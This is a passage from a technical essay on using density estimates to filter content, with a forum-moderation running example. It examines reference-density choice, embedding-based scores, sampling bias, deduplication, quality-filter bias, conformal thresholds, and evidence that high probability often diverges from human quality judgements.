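The entropy of q cancels, so a source no longer scores well just because its inputs vary little. Its score depends on whether it is closer to the model or to the reference.

Choosing the reference is difficult because different references can rank the same replies differently. Suppose "Just google it" makes up 0.1 per cent of accepted replies, 2 per cent of all replies to the forum and 0.001 per cent of general web text. Polite thank-you notes make up 5 per cent of accepted replies, 5 per cent of all replies and 0.5 per cent of web text. Relative to all replies, the ratio is 0.05 for "Just google it" and 1 for the thank-you notes, so the thank-you notes rank higher. Relative to web text, the ratios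 are 100 and 10, so "Just google it" ranks higher. The second comparison measures how characteristic a reply is of the forum, which is not what the moderators want to know.

Le Lan and Dinh note that a reference density amounts to an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. A plain density score also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform reference. But a distribution uniform in hours is not uniform in the logarithm of hours, so whoever chooses the coordinates also chooses the reference, usually without meaning to.

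### Whitened CLIP

Several recent methods address the choice of coordinates by making the embeddings Gaussian. *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (Betser, Levi and Gilboa, 2025) applies a linear map to embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The map gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and removes correlations between coordinates. The paper then treats each transformed embedding as a standard Gaussian vector, so shorter vectors get higher likelihoods. It uses these likelihoods to find artefacts in generated images, to rank shifts between datasets and to measure the complexity of texts.

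Whitening is linear, so it doesn't change the ranking under a single Gaussian. The norm |w| equals the Mahalanobis distance of the original embedding from the mean. The Gaussian assumption makes the score simple to compute and interpret, and some evidence supports it. Betser and colleagues checked it with the Anderson–Darling and D'Agostino–Pearson tests. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why contrastive training, the kind used for CLIP, produces approximately Gaussian embeddings, and reports nearly Gaussian features in pretrained models.

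However, both of those normality tests examine one variable at a time. If one coordinate is Gaussian and a second is the first multiplied by 1 or -1 at random, each is Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but the points they form lie on two crossing lines.

### Reading an input density from an encoder

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution during training. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns by predicting the embedding of one view of an input from another view, such as a different crop of the same photograph. Without a further constraint, the encoder could predict perfectly by giving every input the same vector. The Gaussian target prevents this. To apply it, the method projects the embeddings onto random lines and compares each projection with a one-dimensional Gaussian (*SPHERE-JEPA*, 2026).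 A theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches.

If an encoder mapped its training data exactly to a standard Gaussian, a density estimator fitted to the embeddings would be of little use. It would fit the same Gaussian whatever the training data were, and would rank inputs only by their embeddings' distance from the mean. The information about which inputs are common would be in how the encoder stretches the input space.

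Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, use that stretching to estimate the density of the inputs. Their JEPA-SCORE is

JS(x) = Σ log σ_i(J(x)),

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder at the input x, and the σ_i are its singular values, the factors by which it stretches small changes in different directions. To spread a crowded group of inputs over a standard Gaussian, an encoder has to stretch the space around them, so a high score indicates a dense region.

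JEPA-SCORE leaves out the Gaussian term that a flow's log density would include. If the embeddings are Gaussian, that term has a standard deviation of only about 20 nats in 768 dimensions, so it matters little when the stretching term varies by much more. Without the Gaussian assumption, there would be no reason to treat the omitted term as nearly constant.

Unlike a flow, an encoder also discards information. If two inputs have the same embedding, the Gaussian constraint can fix their combined probability but not how it is divided between them. Computing a density from the Jacobian therefore requires an assumption about the directions the encoder ignores.

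The result still depends on coordinates, in this case those of the input. If we stored the square root of each pixel's brightness instead of the brightness, the Jacobian would change, and the density of bright images would rise relative to that of dark ones. With text, an encoder has no derivative with respect to a word, because words are discrete. We would have to use the derivative with respect to the token vectors, whose coordinates are learned in training.

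Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, used JEPA-SCORE to steer an image generator towards rare images. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images that scored lowest with DINOv2, an encoder from the same broad family as JEPAs, 60 per cent were birds and 24 per cent were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. The 25 images farthest from their nearest neighbours came from a wider range of classes. Park and Um interpret the low scores as a sign of rarity in the real world.

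The ostriches are only weak evidence for that interpretation. DINOv2 predates the method that *LeJEPA* uses to make embeddings Gaussian, so the theory may not apply to it. DINOv2's density ranking of CIFAR-10 was also the exception in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, who suspected that enlarging the small images had disrupted the ranking.

### What the Gaussian assumption provides, and its limits

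A JEPA has to keep related views close together as well as produce Gaussian embeddings, which limits the maps it can learn. The density of those embeddings may therefore have some meaning, despite Le Lan and Dinh's swapping argument. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) treat the inputs as generated by hidden variables, such as the position of an object in a photograph. They prove that LeJEPA recovers these variables up to a linear map if related views differ by a particular kind of random noise.

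If the hidden variables are standard Gaussian, the only linear maps that keep them standard Gaussian are rotations and reflections, which preserve distance from the mean. These maps cannot produce the swap, so the density of an embedding correctly reflects the density of the hidden variables. The Gaussian assumption can therefore settle the choice of coordinates if the hidden variables have that distribution.

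Many hidden variables lie on surfaces such as spheres and tori. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) give two examples: a viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the two joint angles of a robot arm form a torus. They prove that if the hidden variables are uniform on a sphere, an encoder with a spherical target can recover them up to a rotation or reflection. In their experiments, a target with the wrong shape distorted the hidden variables.

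The distortion can create differences in density that are not in the data. Even if all viewing directions are equally common, a Gaussian target gives some embeddings higher density than others. With the uniform spherical target of *SPHERE-JEPA*, all embeddings would have the same density, so density could not be used to rank them.

Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026), in *LeCellModel*, apply JEPA-SCORE to measurements of gene activity in single cells. They found that replacing the Gaussian constraint with one that controls only means, variances and correlations weakened the score. Even with the full constraint, they treat the score as a relative measure, not a calibrated log density, because their data break the theory's assumptions. For example, the measurements are sparse counts, and the training also removes differences between laboratory batches. Across cell types, the score followed the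 number of cells of each type in the dataset, which depended on how researchers had sampled the tissue as well as on biology. Karin and colleagues therefore compare scores only between cells of the same type.

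## How data collection decides where density is high

In the single-cell study, density partly measured how researchers had sampled the tissue. To describe this effect in general, let p(x) be the density of the population of interest and s(x) the chance that an item at x enters the dataset. The density of the collected data is then

p_collected(x) = s(x) p(x) / ∫ s(t) p(t) dt.

The integral is the overall chance of collection, and dividing by it keeps the total probability at 1. If s is the same everywhere, it cancels, so sampling bias arises only when s varies.

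Suppose the cooking forum's members write equal numbers of replies about baking and canning, but a server failure has left the archive with 80 per cent of the baking replies and 20 per cent of the canning replies. Baking then makes up 80 per cent of the reference set. A larger sample from the same archive would only make the moderators more certain that baking is four times as common as canning, because a good estimator converges to the density of the collected data.

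The moderators can't detect the loss from the archive alone, because a complete archive of a forum with four baking replies for every canning reply would look the same. More generally, almost any population density q could have produced the same data if the chance of collection were proportional to p_collected(x)/q(x). The moderators can undo the distortion only if they know the chance of collection or can model it, perhaps from server logs. Even then, they can't correct for a kind of reply that is missing entirely from the archive.

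If one item is a hundred times more likely to be collected than another, their log densities differ by an extra 4.6 nats. Differences in spread can produce hundreds of nats in 768 dimensions, so sampling bias matters most between items that would otherwise have similar densities. Misleading densities can also have other causes, since some image models assigned higher densities to simple images even after training on a single complex one.

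### The density of accepted items

Moderation selects items too. Let p(x) now be the density of all submitted items and a(x) the acceptance rate, the chance that moderators accept an item at x. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | accepted) = a(x) p(x) / P(accepted).

P(accepted) is the overall acceptance rate, which is the same for every x. The density of accepted items at x is therefore proportional to the acceptance rate at x times the density of submitted items at x.

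| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 50 |
| Accepted | 450 | 45 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 90% |
| Share of all submissions | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Share of accepted items | 90.9% | 9.1% |

If the two types occupy equal volumes, accepted items are ten times as dense at A as at B, although moderators accept a far larger share of B submissions. In logarithms, A's density is 2.30 nats higher. Having 18 times as many submissions adds 2.89 nats, and A's lower acceptance rate subtracts 0.59.

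The accepted items alone can't show which type the moderators prefer. If members had submitted 500 items of type A and 90 of type B, the same 450 and 45 acceptances would mean rates of 90 and 50 per cent, the reverse of the table. Recovering the rates requires either the rejected items or an unlabelled sample of everything submitted. With the unlabelled sample, the moderators can use the density ratio from the dough example to rank items by acceptance rate.

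### Species maps from sightings

Ecologists have the same problem when they map where a species lives using museum records and chance sightings. These presence-only data show where someone saw the species, but not where someone looked and failed to find it. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) describes the sites of recorded sightings as draws from the species' distribution multiplied by the distribution of survey effort. People survey more near towns and roads, and towns tend to be built on fertile soil, so a model may wrongly link a bird to fertile soil.

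One study showed how uneven survey effort distorts distribution maps, using an artificial species in Ontario whose true distribution was known. It simulated surveys that were up to 100 times as intense in the south as in the north and continued each until it had 200 sightings. A model that received both the sightings and the sites where surveyors had found nothing stayed close to the true distribution even under the strongest bias. A model that received the sightings and 10,000 random locations got worse quickly as the bias increased. When the south had 50 times the survey effort of the north, this second model's map was only weakly related to the true distribution. Real survey effort can vary by a factor of tens of thousands.

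For real species, Phillips and colleagues changed the comparison data. Instead of random locations, they used every site with a record of any species in the same broad group, such as all birds. The same people tend to record all these species in similar ways, so the comparison sites should have roughly the same survey bias as the sightings. The bias then cancels in the ratio:

s(x) a(x) p(x) / (s(x) p(x)) = a(x).

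Here a(x) is the chance that the species is present in conditions x, and p(x) describes how common those conditions are. The constants are left out.

They tested this on 226 species from six regions, using separate surveys that recorded both presence and absence. The average AUROC of Maxent, a density estimation method, rose from 0.728 to 0.757. Three regression methods improved by similar amounts, and the choice of comparison data mattered about as much as the choice of method. The gains were largest where the records were most biased. For the golden-crowned kinglet, a bird found across most of Ontario, the uncorrected map looked much like a map of survey effort, and the correction raised Maxent's AUROC from 0.338 to 0.841.

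A biased test would have hidden the improvement. When Phillips and colleagues compared the test sightings with random locations instead of recorded absences, the uncorrected Maxent models scored 0.820 and the corrected ones 0.717. The test sites had much the same bias as the training sites, so models scored higher if they predicted where people had looked. The forum's moderators would make the same mistake if they judged their density estimate only by how well it recognised other replies from the damaged archive.

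### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Developers of language models often filter web text by its resemblance to sources they consider good. The filter for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a classifier that distinguished Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of web pages. It used counts of words and phrases instead of embeddings, but the odds from such a classifier still estimate a density ratio, the density of the reference sources divided by that of the web. A page's score therefore depends on who writes for the reference sources.

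Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among the 968 schools with suitable data, average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas. With the other factors held constant, going from an entirely urban county to an entirely rural one lowered the score by about 7 percentage points, and doubling local home values raised it by 1 point. Together, the factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

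The topic of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. The scores had little connection with other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the filter's scores far better than the marks did.

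In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who had made them, then ran ten filters for quality or for English. Discarding the 10 per cent of pages that scored lowest on a GPT-3-type filter would remove 33 per cent of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on the quality classifiers, although the relationship was weak. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from East Asia as those from Northern Europe, partly because some of the East Asian pages mixed languages. The filters did not consistently favour the powerful, since individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages and filter scores had no significant relationship with a country's economic output.

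In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier identified it in 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and in 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Of 16 filters tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in the English associated with white Americans. However, the classifier made many mistakes. Native speakers who checked its selections from one dataset found features of the variety in fewer than half, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

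The pattern also occurs with embeddings. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP, the image and text encoder from the previous section, to select image–caption pairs. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions.

### Duplicated text

Copying can also make a region dense. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word passage about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages that its makers had already tried to deduplicate. In a kernel estimate, that many copies would add 11 nats to the log of the passage's contribution to the density.

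Near-duplicates made up 14 per cent of a news dataset and 3 per cent of C4, where one cluster had 250,933 members. Many of those in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as place names or dates. News articles often recurred because several sites had published the same story. Repetition may be some evidence of quality when a news editor chose to reprint an article, but not when a program filled in a travel advertisement for every pair of airports.

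Language models can exaggerate differences in how often passages occur in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in training appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original data.

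A document's quality does not consistently rise or fall with its number of copies. *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records the size of the group. In French, quality filters removed an above-average share of the documents that occurred only once, and also of the most heavily copied ones. Most other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern. This would be weak evidence alone because quality filters are biased, but test models trained on documents with different numbers of copies gave results that closely matched those of the filters.

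*FineWeb2* therefore repeats documents up to ten times in training. The most repeated documents come from the group sizes that pass the filters most often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, treats group size as a sign of "implicit density" and gives larger groups more weight, but limits the weight of very large groups because they tend to be spam or boilerplate.

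### What deduplication can correct

Deduplication corrects the density if the extra copies come from the collection process and not from the population of interest. On the forum, 50 copies of a reply that a bot posted should probably count once. But if 50 members independently advise someone to rest the dough, a density estimate should reflect their agreement, and removing 49 of the replies would hide that agreement.

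Deduplication doesn't restore a natural distribution either. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a language model, describes controlled repetition as the main benefit of removing near-duplicates. Its developers can then choose how often each kind of document appears instead of keeping the frequencies of the source data.

Searches for copied text also miss some duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that occurred up to about 100 times, but not of passages that occurred more often. The paper suggests that any method fast enough for such large datasets will miss some copies.

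Embeddings can help find documents that have the same meaning but different wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded about 190 million web documents, already deduplicated by text, as 768-dimensional vectors. In samples of up to about a million documents, the average distance from a document to its nearest neighbour shrank at a predictable rate as the sample grew. Above 10 million, it shrank much faster, so large collections contain more near-repetitions of meaning than would be predicted from small samples. In a dataset of computer-generated text, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that sample size.

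One method for removing such repetitions, SemDeDup, groups the embeddings into clusters and drops items that are too similar to others in the same cluster. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) applied it to two image datasets and kept 63 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. The similarity thresholds were chosen to reach the desired dataset sizes, not to match a definition of a duplicate. SemDeDup thins out crowded regions, so a density estimate fitted afterwards depends partly on the chosen threshold.

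### Word frequency in embeddings

Word frequencies in the encoder's own training data can affect where it places an input. While developing BERT-flow, which an earlier section described, Bohan Li and colleagues found that BERT's vectors for common words lie close to the origin and close together, while those for rare words lie farther out and are more spread out. A reply about soaking maize in slaked lime might therefore get an unusual vector partly because its words were rare in the encoder's training text. Collecting more maize replies would add points near that vector but would not change the encoder.

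Images may show a similar pattern. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) found that the squared distance of CLIP image embeddings from their mean had a correlation of −0.63 with the log-likelihood from Whitened CLIP and −0.73 with the length of the embedding before normalisation. They interpret a higher likelihood and a greater length as signs that an image is frequent, so frequent images would lie nearer the mean. But neither measure counts how often similar images occur, and the Whitened CLIP likelihood is itself based on distance from a mean.

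### Importance weighting

If the chance of collection is known, one can give each item a weight of 1/s(x), so that an item with a 20 per cent chance of collection counts five times. More generally, to estimate the average of some quantity g over a target population from collected data, use

E_target[g(x)] = E_collected[w(x) g(x)], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_collected(x).

This works because multiplying p_collected by w gives p_target. In a kernel density estimate, each kernel gets its item's weight instead of an equal weight.

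Reweighting collected data to represent a target population requires the data to include every kind of item in that population. If the quantity being estimated involves labels, such as whether moderators accept a reply, the relation between items and labels must also be the same in the collected data as in the target population, a condition called covariate shift. For example, reweighting a lenient forum's archive would not make its acceptance decisions valid for a strict forum.

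Large weights also make the estimate noisy. Suppose the archive had kept every baking reply and 1 per cent of the canning replies. A reference set of 10,000 would then have about 9,900 baking replies and 100 canning replies, and each canning reply would get a weight of 100. The useful sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)² / Σw², would be only about 390.

Even perfect weights would correct only the bias in collection. The density of accepted replies would still be proportional to a(x) p(x), so type A would still outrank type B.

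### Learning from accepted and unlabelled items

Positive-unlabelled learning estimates the acceptance rate from accepted items and an unlabelled sample of all submissions. One simple version trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets, although the unlabelled set also contains accepted items. Phillips and colleagues derive what such a classifier estimates. If a fraction π of the training examples come from the accepted set, its ideal output is

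g(x) = 1 / (1 + r / a(x)), where r = P(accepted) × (1 − π) / π.

In the example with types A and B, the overall acceptance rate is 495/950, or 0.521. If the two sets are equally large, r is also 0.521, and the classifier's output is 0.49 for A and 0.63 for B. These outputs rank the types correctly but are not their acceptance rates. Inverting the formula to a(x) = r g(x) / (1 − g(x)) gives the acceptance rates, 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. The inversion requires the overall acceptance rate, which cannot be calculated from the two sets alone.

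The unlabelled items must have the same collection bias as the accepted ones. Whether an item enters the data must also be unrelated to acceptance once x is known. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a plant that grows on disturbed ground near roads, where people also do most of their surveying. Unless disturbance is among the variables, the method can't separate where the plant grows from where people survey. On the forum, the second condition could fail if the archive had lost mostly newcomers' replies, moderators were stricter with newcomers, and the embeddings did not show who wrote a reply.

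The unlabelled sample must also include replies that moderators later removed, so it has to come from a separate record of what people submitted. If someone takes the sample from the public forum after moderation, both sets contain only accepted replies, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the classifier has nothing to learn.

### Estimating the ratio directly

A classifier like this one estimates a density ratio without estimating either density, so it avoids combining the errors of two separate estimates. In high dimensions, each of those errors can be hundreds of nats. Other methods fit the ratio directly as a function of x. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) discusses links between three common species models, including Maxent and logistic regression. All three compare sightings with a sample of background locations.

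Uchiyama and colleagues point out that CLIP and similar encoders already contain such ratios. During training, the encoder learns to distinguish the text that belongs with an image from texts that belong with other images. If there are ν random texts for every matching one, the ideal probability that a text t matches an image i is p(t | i) / (p(t | i) + ν p(t)). The odds are therefore proportional to p(t | i) / p(t). The same argument with the roles exchanged gives

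p(i | t) / p(i) = exp(c ⟨v_i, v_t⟩) / Z(t),

where ⟨v_i, v_t⟩ is the inner product of the image and text embeddings, c is a learned scale, and Z(t) does not depend on the image.

They used this to weight training data with a single prompt. To train a new pet-recognition model, for example, they weighted each image by its estimated ratio for "A photo of pets". At the checkpoints from the fourth to the sixth pass through the data, test accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than without weighting.

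The weights varied much less than the formula implies, because Uchiyama and colleagues reduced c from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. This raises each weight to about the power of 0.1, so a ratio of 1,000 becomes a weight of about 2. They also acknowledge that the method relies on the ratios in CLIP's training data suiting the new use. Weighting by a prompt such as "a good answer" would therefore favour whatever web pages associate with those words, which may differ from what the forum's moderators accept.

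In another experiment, a small model was trained on a quarter of a dataset. Keeping the pairs whose captions lay farthest from the mean caption raised accuracy on ImageNet from 2.5 to 3.1 per cent, but keeping those whose images lay farthest from the mean image lowered it to 1.1 per cent. Filtering by how well each image matched its caption, a direct measure of what the training needed, raised it to 5.1 per cent.

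### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold controls how often a filter wrongly rejects items, even if its density estimate is poor. The filter's designer chooses a permitted rejection rate α and scores n calibration items that were not used to fit the estimator. The filter then rejects any new item that scores below the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

With 1,000 calibration replies and α = 0.05, k is 50. If the new reply comes from the same source as the calibration replies, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, assuming no ties. Its chance of being among the lowest 50 is 50/1,001, just under 5 per cent. This result depends only on ranks, so it holds for any score. The moderators' earlier threshold of 1,180 nats, which 95 per cent of held-out replies exceeded, follows nearly the same rule.

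The 5 per cent rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration replies, the true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 5 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points. The 5 per cent is also an average over kinds of reply. If 2 per cent of replies concern canning, the filter could reject all of them and about 3 per cent of the others and still reject only 5 per cent overall.

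The moderators could fix this with a separate threshold for canning replies if they had enough of those replies to calibrate it. With fewer than 19 calibration replies, k is zero and the rule can't reject anything at the 5 per cent level. If the archive has lost all its canning replies, the original threshold provides no guarantee for them. Importance weights can adjust a conformal threshold for a known sampling bias, but calculating them requires the same density ratio as before, and they can't replace a missing group.

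The guarantee also does not cover quality. If the calibration set contains all submitted replies, about 95 per cent of future submissions will pass, and these could include every copy of "Just google it". If it contains only accepted replies, and future accepted replies come from the same source, the filter will reject at most about 5 per cent of the replies that moderators would accept, but a filter that accepts everything also meets this guarantee.

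## Likelihood compared with human judgements of quality

People would approve of the replies that a density filter accepts only to the extent that density follows human judgement. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, compared two common ways to judge an image model, by its average log-likelihood on new images and by how the images it generates look. The two measures are largely independent in high dimensions.

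### Good likelihood with poor samples, and the reverse

Suppose p is the density of an excellent image model and q is the density of white noise. Theis and colleagues mix them:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

Anyone who generates images from m gets noise 99 per cent of the time. But m(x) is always at least 0.01 p(x), so

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100.

The mixture's log density for a whole image is therefore never more than 4.61 nats below that of the excellent model. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this is at most 0.0015 nats per pixel value. The log-likelihoods that different models assign to a single photograph of this kind can differ by thousands of nats.

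A model can also produce excellent samples and have a poor likelihood. For example, a kernel density estimate with a tiny bandwidth places a very narrow Gaussian on every training image. Each sample then looks like a training image with invisible noise, but a new photograph falls between the Gaussians and gets an extremely low density. If this model replaces the white noise in the mixture, at least 99 per cent of the samples look like training images, and the log-likelihood again drops by at most 4.61 nats.

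The quality of a model's samples is also a poor guide to how well the model ranks individual images. In the mixture with white noise, a noise image takes about 8 bits per pixel value to encode, compared with about 3.5 for a photograph under a flow such as Glow. The photograph's log density is therefore roughly 9,600 nats higher, even though the mixture generates noise 99 times as often as photographs. Both are possible because there are far more possible noise images than photographs. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification: for any real photograph, the good model's density p is so much larger than the noise density q that the mixture predicts the same label as the good model would.

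They also found that a kernel estimate can rank models in the wrong order. Researchers who could not calculate a model's likelihood often fitted a kernel estimate to the model's samples and used it to score new images. On handwritten digits, an estimate fitted to samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while one fitted to samples from a simple model based on k-means, which groups data around cluster averages, scored higher, at 313. This is probably because blurred averages tend to be closer to new digits than other real digits are. If the data in a cluster have variance 1 in each of d directions, the squared distance from a new point averages 2d to another member but only d to the cluster's mean.

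### The densest images from a diffusion model

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. An ordinary diffusion sampler adds a little fresh randomness at each step as it removes noise. Their sampler works in two stages:

1. Run an ordinary sampler until the image reaches a chosen noise level.
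2. Continue from there to a clean image, but leave out the fresh randomness.

If the data were Gaussian, the second stage would end at the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For real images, the second stage only approximates this result, because exact tracking would require third derivatives of the log density. Karczewski and colleagues compared the approximation's results with 512 ordinary completions on CIFAR-10. At every noise level they tried, all the ordinary completions had lower density than the approximation's results.

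The densest images did not look like photographs. When the sampler stopped adding randomness early, at a high noise level, it produced blank images. Stopping at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and stopping late gave blurred pictures. This happened with models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images, just as draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never land near its peak.

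They then blurred 192 photographs of faces at six strengths and scored the results along with the originals. More blur always meant higher density. Across all 1,344 images, log density had a 97 per cent correlation with compressed PNG file size, a measure of the information in an image, and smaller files scored higher. That figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because six-sevenths of the images were blurred copies and blurring changes both density and file size. Lu and colleagues found a weaker correlation on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

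Karczewski and colleagues conclude that an image generator should avoid regions of very high density as well as very low density. They call the images unnatural based on their own inspection rather than a survey of viewers, but few people would consider a blank square a good portrait.

### Realistic images from sparse regions

Low density does not imply low quality either. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) set out to generate unusual but realistic images. They fitted a Gaussian to the embeddings of each ImageNet class and changed the diffusion sampler to move images towards lower density under that Gaussian.

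A gentle push towards sparse regions of the embedding space worked, but a strong one produced badly distorted images. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a second push, based on a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones. With both, the sampler produced realistic images with unusual viewpoints, backgrounds and poses. The sparse regions thus contain both good and distorted images, and the sampler needed a separate classifier to steer it towards the good ones.

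They also scored images with DenseFlow, a normalising flow that works on pixels, using negative log-likelihood, where a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.4 for real photographs, 2.8 for the new images from sparse regions, and 1.2 for sketches, which are rare in ImageNet. The new images had low density in the embedding space but high density in the pixel space. The diffusion model's own likelihood was no better a guide. On 2,000 real photographs, it correlated poorly with two standard measures of how crowded the surrounding embeddings were.

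Embedding density came closer to human perception than the other kind of density. Within a class such as zebras or tennis balls, photographs became visibly harder to recognise as embedding density fell, though a photograph can be hard to recognise and still be excellent.

### The probability of a text

Much of the evidence about text concerns the probability that a language model assigns to a string of words, which is a different quantity from the density of the string's embedding. The model predicts one token at a time, so

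log P(s) = Σ log P(w_i | w_1, ..., w_(i−1)), summed over the tokens of s.

A reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so adding a token never raises the total. If the tokens of a cooking reply have a typical probability of 0.1, a 12-token reply has a log probability of −27.6 nats. Adding an equally predictable sentence of the same length lowers it to −55.3, even if that sentence contains the most useful advice. An embedding has 768 coordinates whatever the length of the reply, so its density has no built-in penalty for length.

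String probability and embedding density also differ on paraphrases. "Rest the dough" and "Let the pastry stand" might have nearly the same embedding, and so nearly the same density, while one string is much more probable than the other. Studies of string probability therefore can't show how an embedding density would behave, but they do test the assumption behind both scores, that people prefer whatever is more probable.

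### When the most probable translation is empty

Machine translation systems choose among possible translations by probability, but there are too many to check them all. They usually use beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial translations and drops the rest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to identify the most probable translation. Because each new token lowers a translation's probability, the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used this method with a neural model to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

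The model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. It did better because it missed the most probable translation in 57.7 per cent of cases.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, which produces an empty translation. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of 0.0008. The model gives a probability of 0.999 to producing some translation, yet no single translation is as probable as the empty one. The problem was worse for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty.

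Most of the loss in quality disappeared when length was held fixed. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, which was feasible for roughly half of the test set. On those sentences, exact search scored 37.9, slightly above the 37.0 for beam search. So probability was a reasonable guide to quality among translations of equal length, but a very poor one when lengths differed.

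*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the empty translations became very rare after two changes to training: dropping label smoothing, which reserves some probability for every wrong token, and adding sentence pairs with machine-made translations. But among each model's most probable candidates, the ranking by probability was still close to random with respect to quality. The paper suggests that the models could separate good translations from bad ones only coarsely. Ren, Luo and colleagues found a similar limit when they scored summaries by their embeddings.

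### Repetition and the fall in ratings

In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a language model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 passages from the web. They measured each continuation's perplexity under the same model and checked whether it ended in a loop.

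| How the text was chosen | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| The most probable token at every step | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Random draws from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Random draws from the top 95 per cent of the probability | 13.1 | 0.4% |

At a perplexity of 12.4, 200 tokens of the human text have a log-probability about 420 nats lower than 200 tokens of the repetitive text, which has a perplexity of 1.5 and is much worse to read. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, which sustains the repetition. Text sampled from the full vocabulary, by contrast, included too many improbable tokens and often became incoherent.

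Researchers disagreed about the cause. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the gap is a property of human language, because people avoid stating the obvious, so they did not expect larger models alone to close it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective, which they said leads models to assign too much probability to repeats and common words. When they added a penalty for these, beam search produced less repetitive text, and human evaluators rated it above text from the best sampling methods of the time. Their result shows that the loops were partly a fault of the fitted model, but it is compatible with the idea that people say things that are hard to predict even with a good model.

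In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, covering a wide range of probabilities, on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log probability up to −58 nats and then fell. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 nats was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

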